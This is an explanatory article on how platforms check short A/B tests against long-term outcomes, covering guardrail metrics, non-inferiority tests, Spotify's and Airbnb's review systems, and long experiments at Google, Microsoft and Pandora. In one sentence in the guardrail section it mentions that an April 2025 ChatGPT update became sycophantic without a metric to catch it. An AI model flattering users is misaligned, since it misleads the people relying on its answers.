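# Guardrail metrics, long-term holdouts, surrogate indices and satisfaction surveys as checks on misleading short-term metrics

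## How platforms test changes and why early results can mislead

Online platforms use guardrail metrics, long-term holdouts, surrogate indices and satisfaction surveys to check the results of short experiments. Search engines, social networks, streaming services and online shops constantly change their products. They usually decide whether to keep a change by trying it on a random sample of users for a week or two and comparing a few metrics. Companies usually care more about later results, such as yearly revenue or whether people still use the product a year later, and a change can improve the early metrics while making these later results worse.

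### From random assignment to launch decision

The basic experiment is the A/B test, in which a program randomly assigns each user to one of two groups. The control group keeps the existing product, and the treatment group gets the same product with one change, such as a new ranking formula or a longer headline on advertisements. Returning users see the same version on every visit, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. The platform logs what both groups do and uses the logs to compute metrics. Because assignment is random, the season, the news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

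That difference is the treatment effect. Analysts usually express it as a percentage of the control group's average:

treatment effect (%) = (treatment average − control average) / control average × 100

If control users make 5.00 visits in a fortnight and treatment users make 5.05, the estimated effect is +1%. The true effect may be different, because chance can put more of the frequent visitors in one group. Analysts therefore put a confidence interval around the estimate. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments, on average. If the whole interval lies above or below zero, analysts call the effect statistically significant. For most metrics, the interval narrows with the square root of the number of users, so halving its width takes four times as many users.

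Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users that each group needs for 80% power:

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × ω / τ²

Here τ is the effect the team wants to detect, ω is the metric's variance across users, z is the threshold for significance (1.96 in the usual two-sided test), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose 90% of a subscription service's members renew each month, so that ω is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. To detect a rise from 90% to 90.1%, the service would need about 1.4 million members in each group, and to detect a rise half as large, it would need about 5.6 million.

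Most changes to a digital product have very small effects on retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and few experiments include enough people to detect them. Chou, who works at Netflix, calls an outcome that directly measures business success, such as retention, a north-star metric. Teams usually rely instead on a proxy metric, which substitutes for the north star and can be measured quickly. Viewing hours might be a proxy for renewals. A proxy helps when the real outcome arrives too late, and also when the outcome is already visible but changes too little to distinguish from noise.

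A team ultimately judges an experiment by its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), which is often a weighted combination of several metrics. Kohavi, Tang and Xu argue that a team must be able to measure the OEC during the experiment and have reason to believe it drives the company's long-term goals. Profit fails the long-term requirement because a company can increase it for a few weeks by raising prices.

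*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how teams at Microsoft decide whether to launch a change after a test ends. They first check that the data are sound, for instance that the relative sizes of the two groups match the design. They then look at the OEC, and after that at metrics they do not want the change to harm, such as page load time. Most teams compute hundreds of metrics but base the decision on a handful and use the rest to check it. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were supposed to improve, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

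### Scale and duration

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of experiments at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users. The lower figure is about 27 new experiments a day. The paper came out of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, depending largely on how often people use the service. An experiment on a social network may yield enough data in under a week, while one on a travel site has to run long enough for people to book trips. An earlier survey of 13 organizations, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

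The participants agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first and usually monitor them by the quarter or the year. They also agreed that running ordinary experiments long enough to observe those outcomes would be infeasible. The dominant practice is to measure a short-run effect and extrapolate. In the paper's example, a team changes a ranking algorithm, has seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits, and wants to know the effect on daily active users six months later. These estimates are only one input to a launch decision, since managers also weigh costs and benefits that no aggregate metric captures.

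Extrapolating from the first few days of a test can mislead even when the change has no effect. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that, in a 21-day test of such a change, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the bounds that apply on the last day, and the second day's estimate has a 55% chance. As data accumulate, the estimate drifts back toward zero, which looks like a trend. One of their graphs shows an effect climbing steadily for four days, as if users were warming to a new feature, even though both groups had received the same product.

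More data solves that problem but not proxy divergence, in which a change truly improves the proxy metric while the outcome it is meant to track stays flat or gets worse.

### The Bing ranking bug

The standard example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its executives' two leading long-term goals were query share (Bing's portion of all search engine queries in a month) and revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. Then a bug in an experiment made Bing show very poor results to users in the treatment group. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

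Kohavi and colleagues attribute both increases to the bad results. People who did not find what they wanted rephrased their searches, which added queries. People also clicked on more advertisements, because these had become more useful relative to the ordinary results. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

The team could learn little from revenue alone, because the bug raised it by more than a genuine success did. The success came in 2012, when a Bing developer tested a longer title line for advertisements. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and the main measures of user experience did not significantly worsen. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

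To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The first factor, the number of users, is not useful in an experiment because the design fixes how many users each group has. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous. More queries may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean either that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Bing should want this number to fall, but only if people still complete what they came to do. That leaves sessions per user, which ought to rise when people are satisfied and choose to come back.

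The total can hide this. Suppose a person opens ten sessions a month with two queries in each, making 20 queries. Worse results push the average to 2.2 queries per session, and the total rises 10% to 22. If the person later drops one session in ten, the total falls to 9 × 2.2, or 19.8. Sessions per user are then down 10%, but total queries are only 1% below where they started.

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that Bing's executives and data analysts decided to minimize queries per task or session and maximize the number of tasks or sessions.

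Kohavi and colleagues gave no figure for sessions per user in the buggy experiment, and they inferred the long-run loss instead of measuring it. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) fills part of this gap with a deliberate experiment. In early 2011, the researchers gave half of 2.2 million users an older, weaker ranking algorithm for 47 days. On the first day, these users already made over 2% more distinct queries per session than the control group (3.66 against 3.57). Their sessions per user rose for three days despite the weaker ranking and then declined, but the decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks.

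The average loss was small, since most people's top few results hardly changed. Users in the treatment group were active on 0.3% fewer days and were no more likely to stop using the search engine. The loss was far larger among those who met bad results. Song and colleagues picked out about 5,000 people in each group who first issued one of some 450 badly affected queries after the third week. The treated users' daily sessions fell by about 5% within days and by 20% at the worst point.

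So sessions per user did give the right signal, but late. Its second weakness is low statistical power. With most metrics, a longer test gives a narrower confidence interval. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that variation between users grew almost fast enough to cancel the benefit of the extra data, and the width of the interval changed by less than 10% over 31 days. Narrowing the interval would require more users per day.

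Dmitriev and Wu found the same limit in *Measuring Metrics* (2016), which compared Bing's metrics against a collection of past experiments. Experts had labelled each experiment as good or bad for users, based on user studies and feedback as well as metrics. Queries per user and clicks on advertisements tended to rise when the experience got worse, as the bug would suggest. Sessions per user agreed with the labels least often of the metrics compared, because it rarely moved enough to detect. If people's need for web search is roughly constant, more sessions at Bing means fewer at a competitor, and few single changes shift habits that far in two weeks. Sessions per user was therefore right in principle as a criterion but could seldom settle a test by itself. Among the simple metrics, click rate on the ordinary web results agreed with the labels best.

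### Three ways a metric misleads

The Bing case involved two separate problems. One is that the effect of a change varies over time. Curiosity about a new feature wears off, people used to the old layout need time to adjust, and some learn to ignore part of the page. Usually this alters the size of an effect but not its direction. The workshop participants considered sign reversals, where the short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, to be rare. They expected them mainly from changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. A ranking bug falls into the first category. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because platforms tend to reserve long experiments for their most significant changes.

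The other fault is that a metric can leave out something important. Queries per user doesn't measure whether anyone found an answer, however long the test runs. Such omissions can also make a good change look bad. Dmitriev and Wu describe a metric that counts a query as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. If someone searches for the time in Rome and reads it at the top of the results page without clicking, the query counts as a failure. A team trying to raise that metric would have a reason not to build the feature that displays the time.

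The bug was an accident, but a team with a target for queries or revenue could have produced the same numbers on purpose. The third way a metric misleads is that people learn to change it without changing the outcome. One workshop participant described a hypothetical team that finds that engagement at 7 days correlated with engagement at 60 days in past experiments, then tries to raise the 7-day figure by sending notifications every seven days, which can break that correlation.

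Platforms use four checks against these problems. A guardrail metric is one that a team does not expect to improve with a change but will not allow to worsen beyond a set margin, whatever the OEC shows. Long-running experiments and holdouts withhold one or more changes from a randomly chosen group for months, so that slow effects have time to appear in the comparison with everyone else. A surrogate index combines several early outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one, and the treatment effect on that prediction estimates the long-term effect. Satisfaction surveys ask users directly what they think of the product or of what it showed them, which platforms can only infer from logs of clicks and visits.

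## Guardrail metrics and the rules for stopping a launch

Guardrail metrics require the least extra work of the four checks, because a team can compute them from data that a short experiment already collects. The hard part is deciding from noisy estimates at the end of the test whether a small drop is real and large enough to justify stopping the launch.

### Types of guardrail

Some guardrails check the experiment itself, like the comparison of group sizes that Microsoft's teams make first. If the design splits a million users evenly but the logs contain 502,000 in one group and 498,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 16,000 tests. Analysts call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. It could happen if the new version crashes on old phones before any data reach the logs. The missing users would be those with the worst experience, so the other metrics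 would look better than they should. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that a mismatch usually biases the groups enough to make the results invalid.

Other guardrails measure speed and reliability, using metrics such as page load time, error rates and crashes. Microsoft's teams expect a slightly slower page, since almost any new feature adds code, but generally don't allow a large slowdown. These metrics can give false alarms too. When a test on MSN's home page made links open in a new browser tab, the page's average load time rose by 8.3%, although nothing had become slower. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's stored copy. People in the treatment group still had the page open in the old tab, so these fast reloads dropped out of their average.

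Teams also use guardrails to protect business totals and the user's experience. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* suggests revenue as a guardrail even for changes not intended to affect it, because a cleaner design might show fewer advertisements. Its measures of user experience include uninstalls and customer support requests. It also recommends tracking use of the rest of the product, since a change that increases searches may only draw people away from the home feed.

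Some companies make guardrails compulsory. Every experiment at Spotify must include global guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, and local ones for the part of the app under test (Rydberg, 2026, *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*). In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen alone, about ten a week. Spotify attaches the required guardrails to the home screen, so no team can leave them out.

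A counter-metric takes more thought, because it has to match a particular target. The team works out how it could raise the target without helping anyone, then looks for a metric that would get worse in that case. A simpler sign-up form may attract people who never pay, so *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, a guide from the analytics software company PostHog, pairs sign-ups with the share of users who become paying customers. A team can easily raise clicks on one part of a page by taking them from other parts, so clicks on the whole page are a natural counter-metric. For queries per user at Bing, the counter-metric would be sessions per user.

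Guardrail metrics cover only the failures that someone thought of and knew how to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no metric for sycophancy when it tested its April 2025 ChatGPT update. Guardrail metrics can also miss a severe but rare harm, because it barely changes an average over all users.

### Two tests for harm

Suppose an app keeps 50% of its users from one month to the next, and a team wants to protect that figure while it tests a redesign. The team could use an inferiority test, which triggers an alert if retention is significantly lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Otherwise, the team launches. Alternatively, the team could use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, such as 0.5 percentage points. If the evidence is too weak, the redesign fails the test, even if the team has seen no harm.

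Both tests use the estimated effect and its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. With a one-sided 5% threshold, the rules are:

alert fires if: estimate + 1.645 × standard error < 0

change passes the non-inferiority test if: estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

For an alert, the 5% is the chance of wrongly stopping a change that has no effect, while for a non-inferiority test it is the chance of wrongly passing a change whose true loss equals the margin.

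Chou's formula gives the number of users the non-inferiority test needs for 80% power. The margin replaces the effect to detect, 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided, and the variance of a metric at 50% is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 124,000 users per group

A margin of 0.1 points, one-fifth as wide, takes 25 times as many users, or about 3.1 million per group.

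The table compares the two tests at three sizes of experiment, keeping the margin at 0.5 points.

| Users per group | True loss of retention | Chance that the alert fires | Chance of passing the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 5% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 17% | 5% |
| 124,000 | none | 5% | 80% |
| 124,000 | 0.5 points | 80% | 5% |
| 3.1 million | 0.1 points | 80% | over 99% |

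In the smallest experiment, a redesign that drives away one user in 200 fails to trigger the alert 83% of the time. The non-inferiority test would block it 95% of the time but would also block 83% of harmless changes. Teams that rely on alerts can therefore avoid them by running small tests, whereas having to prove non-inferiority gives teams a reason to collect more data.

In the largest experiment, a change that causes a real loss of 0.1 percentage points can set off the alert and still pass the non-inferiority test, because the loss is clearly within the margin. On a service with 100 million users, that loss would mean 100,000 fewer people coming back.

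Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. Spotify advises teams to start with alerts and add margins later, because inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm. Small losses can also add up. With 124,000 users per group, a change that lowers retention by 0.1 points would pass the non-inferiority test 64% of the time. Twenty such launches would lower retention by two points, four times the 0.5-point margin used to test each one.

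### Spotify's rule for several metrics

Adding guardrails makes a harmless change more likely to be stopped, whether the guardrails use alerts or non-inferiority tests. If ten independent alerts each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 25 alerts, it is 72%. If ten independent non-inferiority tests each have 80% power, a harmless change would pass all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. The actual figures are less extreme because real guardrails are correlated. For example, someone who stops opening an app also stops clicking in it. If all ten metrics were perfectly correlated, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5% and the chance of passing every non-inferiority test would stay at 80%.

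Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify deals with this. Its experimentation platform recommends a launch only if the results meet four conditions:

1. At least one success metric, meaning a metric the team is trying to raise, is significantly better than in the control group.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
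3. No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
4. No test of data quality, such as the one for a sample ratio mismatch, finds a problem.

In the paper's example, a team tries to increase how many minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case listeners only switch from podcasts to music. The platform also checks music minutes, podcast minutes and the share of users who experience a crash for any statistically significant deterioration. This check matters because, in a large experiment, a metric can get significantly worse and still stay within its allowed margin.

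Schultzberg and colleagues show that the common correction for multiple tests, making each threshold stricter, should be applied to success metrics but not to guardrails. If improving any one success metric is enough, a useless change has several chances to look good, so with five success metrics Spotify divides the 5% false positive rate by five. With ten guardrails, a change must pass all ten tests. A harmful change that breaches one margin will pass that guardrail's test at most 5% of the time, even if it passes the other nine. Stricter thresholds would only block more good changes. In the retention example, dividing the 5% by ten would reduce a harmless change's chance of passing a single test from 80% to 47%.

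The correction that guardrails need is more power. If the team accepts a 20% chance of missing a good change and has G guardrails, each test needs this much power:

power per test = 1 − 0.20 / (G + 1)

The extra 1 is for the requirement that a success metric improves. With ten guardrails there are 11 requirements, and each test needs 98.2% power, so a good change fails each requirement at most 1.8% of the time. Its chance of failing at least one is therefore at most 11 × 1.8%, or about 20%, however the metrics are related. The deterioration and quality tests can also stop a good change by mistake, but if their combined false-alarm rate is 1%, the power needed per test rises only to 98.3%.

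This protection requires raising the power of the retention test from 80% to 98.2%, which increases its size from 124,000 to about 279,000 users per group. A company that wants many guardrails must therefore run larger tests, accept wider margins or reject more harmless changes.

The platform's recommendation is not binding. If a change improves its target but harms a guardrail, whether to withdraw it is a judgment call, according to Rydberg. The team has to ask how large the loss is, whether it will last and whether the metric reflects value to users.

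### Airbnb's escalation system

Airbnb, the home rental company, gives that judgment to a wider group. Its teams pursue different goals, such as preventing fraud or increasing revenue, and a change that helps one team's metric can harm another's. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarizes Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara's account of the company's Experiment Guardrails system.

The system escalates a test for review if the estimated loss on a protected metric exceeds a threshold, t. It also escalates a test if its results are too noisy, meaning the standard error is more than a set fraction of t, such as 0.8. For sensitive metrics like revenue, any statistically significant loss triggers a review, however small.

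The threshold applies to the estimate itself, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test. If the standard error is exactly 0.8 × t, a harmless change crosses the threshold about 11% of the time. A change whose true loss equals t stays under the threshold half the time. In the retention example, with t at 0.5 points, Airbnb's precision requirement would take about 31,000 users per group, a quarter of what the non-inferiority test needs, because the evidence it requires is weaker.

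Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that include a smaller share of its users. Otherwise, those tests would have to run longer than the rest to reach the required precision. But with a higher t, a small test can miss a larger percentage loss, and the change will affect everyone once it launches.

One test described by PostHog shows why the reviewers come from several teams. A team responsible for bookings stopped showing the host's house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but guests' review ratings fell, presumably because some guests found out about the rules only after they had paid. The test would have looked like a success if bookings had been the only metric. Ratings were a good counter-metric because they depend on whether the stay matched what the guest expected. However, they take time to collect, since a guest who books in March for August cannot leave a review during a two-week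 test.

Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, reviewers let roughly 80% of these launch and stop the other five or so. PostHog says Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month, so the reviewers stop well under 1% of them. PostHog also says that stopping these five prevents major damage, but the number stopped is not evidence of that. Some of the five may have been false alarms, and some of the 20 that launched may have done harm that the reviewers considered worth the gain.

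The low number of flags also suggests that most tests are far more precise than the minimum in the example. With a standard error of 0.8 × t, two thousand harmless experiments with one guardrail each would produce over 200 flags.

Airbnb has a separate system, Safe Deploys, for problems too urgent for a meeting. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, explain that it exposes a new experiment to users in stages and checks the results during the first 24 hours. If a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, the system shuts the experiment down automatically. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.)

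Before Safe Deploys, nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams increased exposure by hand and watched performance graphs, where significant losses were often hard to see. After a year as the default, Safe Deploys had covered over 85% of experiment starts and helped prevent dozens of incidents. Such a rule suits crashes and broken pages, but it works only if harm moves the metric in the direction the rule treats as bad. A rule based on revenue or queries would not have stopped Bing's ranking bug, because both went up.

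### Spotify's rollback rate

Spotify's published rate, which looks far higher than Airbnb's, measures how often teams abandon a change for any reason. Rydberg reports that 42% of Spotify's experiments end in a rollback after guardrail metrics detect regressions, but his explanation of the figure also includes changes that failed to improve their target, and Spotify's definition of a guardrail metric confirms this. The figure comes from a blog that promotes Confidence, the experimentation platform that Spotify sells to other companies.

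Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of tests end in a launched improvement and about 64% produce valid learning. The 64% includes launches, detected regressions and tests that had enough power but found no effect, according to InfoQ (2025). These figures also don't show how many more changes Spotify would have launched without guardrails, which is the number needed to judge how much harm the guardrails prevent.

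Rydberg describes three common patterns behind the rollbacks: people use one part of the app more and another part less, a change helps the average user but harms a particular group, or an early gain disappears as the novelty wears off. A two-week test can detect a drop in use of another part of the app, and it can detect harm to a group if a guardrail covers that group separately. But it ends too early to detect a reversal that begins in the fifth week, whatever guardrails the team has chosen.

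### Engagement as a guardrail against safety changes

A company can also use guardrails to protect its growth from a safety feature. State attorneys general suing TikTok allege that its managers did this with tools meant to help teenagers control their use of the app. If time spent is the guardrail, a tool that substantially reduces it will fail the check.

The most detailed account is in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), a less redacted version of the complaint the state filed in October 2024. It quotes guidance from TikTok's leadership to keep the effect on time spent "within a reasonable threshold" and not to affect retention. For a dashboard that shows people how long they have used the app, TikTok set a guardrail of at most a 5% drop in minors' time, according to an internal document from September 2021. The staff expected no significant drop because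 the dashboard only informed people. TikTok later found that it did not change minors' use.

American children average nearly two hours a day on TikTok, according to internal documents cited in the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025). A 5% drop in that time would be about six minutes a day.

TikTok's "60-minute limit" for teenagers worked in a similar way. After an hour, a prompt displayed the code 1234, which the user could enter to continue. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok decided against letting users choose their own code because that would create too much friction. An internal presentation from January 2023 listed three success metrics, beginning with public trust through media coverage. Reducing teenagers' time was not among them. Their daily time was instead a guardrail, and if it fell by more than a certain percentage, which the public complaint leaves out, the company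 would have to revisit the design. KION, a California television station, reported from the states' lawsuits that the tool reduced daily use by 1.5 minutes.

Hawai‘i alleges that some TikTok employees "pushed hard" to make a face-retouching tool slightly less prominent for users under 16. The state says TikTok rejected such proposals for an extended period because they would have hurt "key growth metrics."

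A TikTok spokesperson told KION that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. In Axios' *Why Massachusetts is suing TikTok* (2024), company spokesperson Michael Hughes pointed to "robust safeguards" such as default screen-time limits, family pairing and the removal of underage users. In May 2026, a judge allowed the Massachusetts case to go ahead but did not decide whether the allegations are true, according to Insurance Journal's *TikTok Must Face Massachusetts Lawsuit Alleging It Harms Young Users* (2026).

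Companies should track engagement while testing a safety tool, because a sudden fall could mean that the tool has a bug or annoys people so much that they leave. An alert that prompts someone to investigate would cover those cases. An engagement guardrail conflicts with the tool's purpose when the company sets a margin smaller than the reduction in engagement that would help users, because the tool can then pass only if it reduces engagement by less than that amount.

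Witnesses described similar decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in an August 2026 federal trial of a lawsuit that 29 states filed in 2023. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports testimony from George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023. Volichenko said that Meta's leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, by default for younger teenagers. Turning on the safety features by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Internal documents put adoption at 8.7% for Quiet Mode and 1.8% for Take a Break, which lets people set reminders to stop scrolling.

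Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that Meta had promoted the tools without disclosing how few people used them. But he disputed that adoption was still low, and said Meta later turned the tools on by default in Teen Accounts, which launched in 2024.

In separate litigation, plaintiffs allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features it feared would harm growth, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. If so, the company never collected the data that could show how those features would have affected safety and growth.

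The states' trial ended without a verdict when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Associated Press, *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026). Claims by school districts and others remain open. Under the proposed terms, Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily time limits and stop sending them push notifications during weekday school hours. It would have to make these changes even if an experiment showed that they reduced engagement.

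## Experiments on a single change kept running for months

A team worried about losses in the fifth week can run its test past that point. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, according to Sigerson and colleagues. The published tests show how fast effects change and how little of the final effect a two-week test may capture.

### Why effects change over time

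Some effects change over time because people learn to repeat what turned out well and stop doing what turned out badly. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call this user learning in *Novelty and Primacy*. A novelty effect shrinks as interest in something new wears off, while a primacy effect grows as people discover a feature and get used to it.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on MSN's home page in which Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com, its web email service, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the extra clicks on the Mail button fell quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking it because they expected their web email, may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked, and stopped once they understood the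 change. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more people.

An effect can also change over time for reasons unrelated to learning. A discount can bring purchases forward. If 100 people buy this week instead of next month, a two-week test records 100 extra sales, but a two-month test records none. A feature for choosing gifts may help in December and do nothing in February. A ranking change that moves the best items to the top may eventually run out of good items.

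The mix of people in a test also changes, because heavy users show up in the first few days and occasional users arrive later. Suppose a new comment box raises the share of people who comment by 2 percentage points among daily visitors and has no effect on people who visit once a month. The estimated effect starts near 2 points and falls as the monthly visitors arrive, even though the effect on each group stays the same.

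### The exponential curve

Many effects grow quickly at first and then level off. A simple formula for this is:

effect(t) = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here L is the final effect, t is the time since the test began, and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to reach half of L. The effect reaches 75% of L after two half-lives and 87.5% after three.

Participants at the 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe estimated that the effect of ranking changes on a social network's daily active users approaches its final size with a half-life of about one month. If a month is four weeks, the effect at the end of a two-week test is 1 − 2^(−2/4), or about 29%, of its final size. The average over the two weeks is only about 15%, since the effect starts from zero.

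Under Chou's sample-size formula, a test needs about 12 times as many people to detect 29% of an effect as to detect all of it. It would take just over 13 weeks for 90% of the effect to appear.

This curve never changes sign. A sign reversal requires an immediate effect, S, in the opposite direction:

effect(t) = S + L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 1% at once, but people gradually learn to ignore them, which eventually lowers revenue by 2%. If this learning has a half-life of four weeks, the team would measure a gain of 0.4% at two weeks, no effect at four weeks and eventually a loss of 1%.

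A team can't reliably estimate the final effect by fitting this curve to two weeks of data. The early part of the curve is almost a straight line, and many combinations of L and h produce nearly the same line. A final effect of 1% with a four-week half-life gives 0.29% at two weeks, while a final effect of 3% with a 12-week half-life gives 0.33%. Few experiments are precise enough to distinguish these results, so the team has to estimate the half-life from longer tests of similar changes.

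### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Google's search advertising group developed a method for measuring how people learn to ignore advertisements (ads blindness) or to pay more attention to them (ads sightedness). Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a longer A/B test was not enough. Showing more advertisements changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations can hide the much subtler effect of learning. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design.

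The experiment has three stages:

1. Before the treatment, both groups get the usual advertisements, so that the researchers can check that the groups behave alike.
2. For a period of typically about three months, one group continues to get the usual advertisements while the other gets the changed version. Google uses cookies, small files stored in people's browsers, to keep each browser in its group.
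3. Both groups then get the usual advertisements again. The pages no longer differ, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from what people learned during the treatment.

If people who previously saw more advertisements click 2% less often than the control group in the third stage, the learned effect is −2%.

This design gives no result until the treatment has ended. To follow learning as it happens, the researchers added what they call a cookie-day experiment. Each day, Google draws a new random group from a large pool of browsers that almost always get the usual advertisements, and it shows this group the changed version for that day only. The comparison is:

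learned effect on day t = click rate after t days of the change − click rate of people newly exposed to it

Both groups see the changed version on the same day, so the season and other updates affect them equally. They differ only in what they saw before.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the results reasonably well. In the formula above, each change had its own L but all ten shared one h. Once Google knew h, it could estimate the final learned effect before the curve levelled off.

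Whether people became more or less willing to click on advertisements depended on the quality of those they had previously seen or clicked. Better advertisements made them more willing. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the paper behind the method, measures quality by how relevant an advertisement is and how good a page it leads to.

The researchers then built a model that predicts the learned effect from quality measurements available in a short test, and used it in an OEC that accounts for learning. Suppose a change raises revenue by 3% immediately, but the model predicts that people will learn to click 4% less. The long-term effect is 1.03 × 0.96 − 1, a loss of about 1%, so Google should reject the change.

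The model works for a fairly broad range of changes to which advertisements appear, but the team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the team had very few. Several studies also tested similar changes, and the researchers warn that this can make ordinary checks overstate a model's accuracy.

Google used the results in two major decisions. In 2011, it changed the auction that selects and orders ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, although they give no revenue figures. They also say that short tests might have supported showing more ads, so the cut is still among the clearest published cases of long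 experiments changing a decision.

### Microsoft's estimate from ordinary tests

Google's design requires extra groups and a large pool of users, so companies tend to reserve it for changes that they already suspect of causing learning. Microsoft runs more than 1,000 experiments a month. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore proposed a method that needs only the data from an ordinary A/B test. It uses a technique called difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between the two groups at two points in time:

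learned effect = (treatment − control, late in the test) − (treatment − control, at the start)

If the treatment group makes 0.30 more clicks per person than the control group in the first week, but only 0.10 more in the fourth, the estimated learned effect is −0.20.

A formal test of this kind is more reliable than looking for a trend in a graph. In the MSN test, total clicks per person were significantly higher in the treatment group on the first day, not significantly higher over the next few days, and significantly higher again on the last day. The first day's confidence interval overlapped with almost every other day's, so the graph did not show whether the effect was fading. Grouping people by how many days they had been exposed made the decline easier to see, but people with five days of exposure in a short test are probably the most loyal users, who may respond differently from everyone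 else.

Microsoft's method has more statistical power than Google's, but with it, other changes can look like learning. If the gift feature from the earlier example launches in December, the drop in its effect in January would look like a novelty effect. Google's comparison avoids this because both groups see the same version on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large seasonal distortions rare. They recommend their method mainly for finding tests with significant learning, which they say teams should usually run longer.

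### Pandora's 21-month test

Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio company Pandora tested how the number of advertisements affects how much people listen. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from almost 35 million listeners. Pandora put 10% of its listeners in a control group and 1% in each of nine other groups, one for every combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. It assigned new listeners to the groups at random as they signed up.

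The planned range was three to 12 advertisements an hour, but the actual range was 2.7 to 5.0, with 3.6 in the control group. It was narrower because Pandora often had no suitable advertisement to play and the test covered only its mobile apps. Listening habits also affected how many advertisements each person heard, so the researchers estimated the effect by comparing the averages of the randomly assigned groups.

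In the final month, the group with the most advertisements listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Across all groups, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1%.

These effects took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02% early in the test and by 0.07% at the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three. With the one-month half-life from the workshop, the effect would have been over 98% complete after six months, so a team can't assume that half-life applies to advertising on a radio service.

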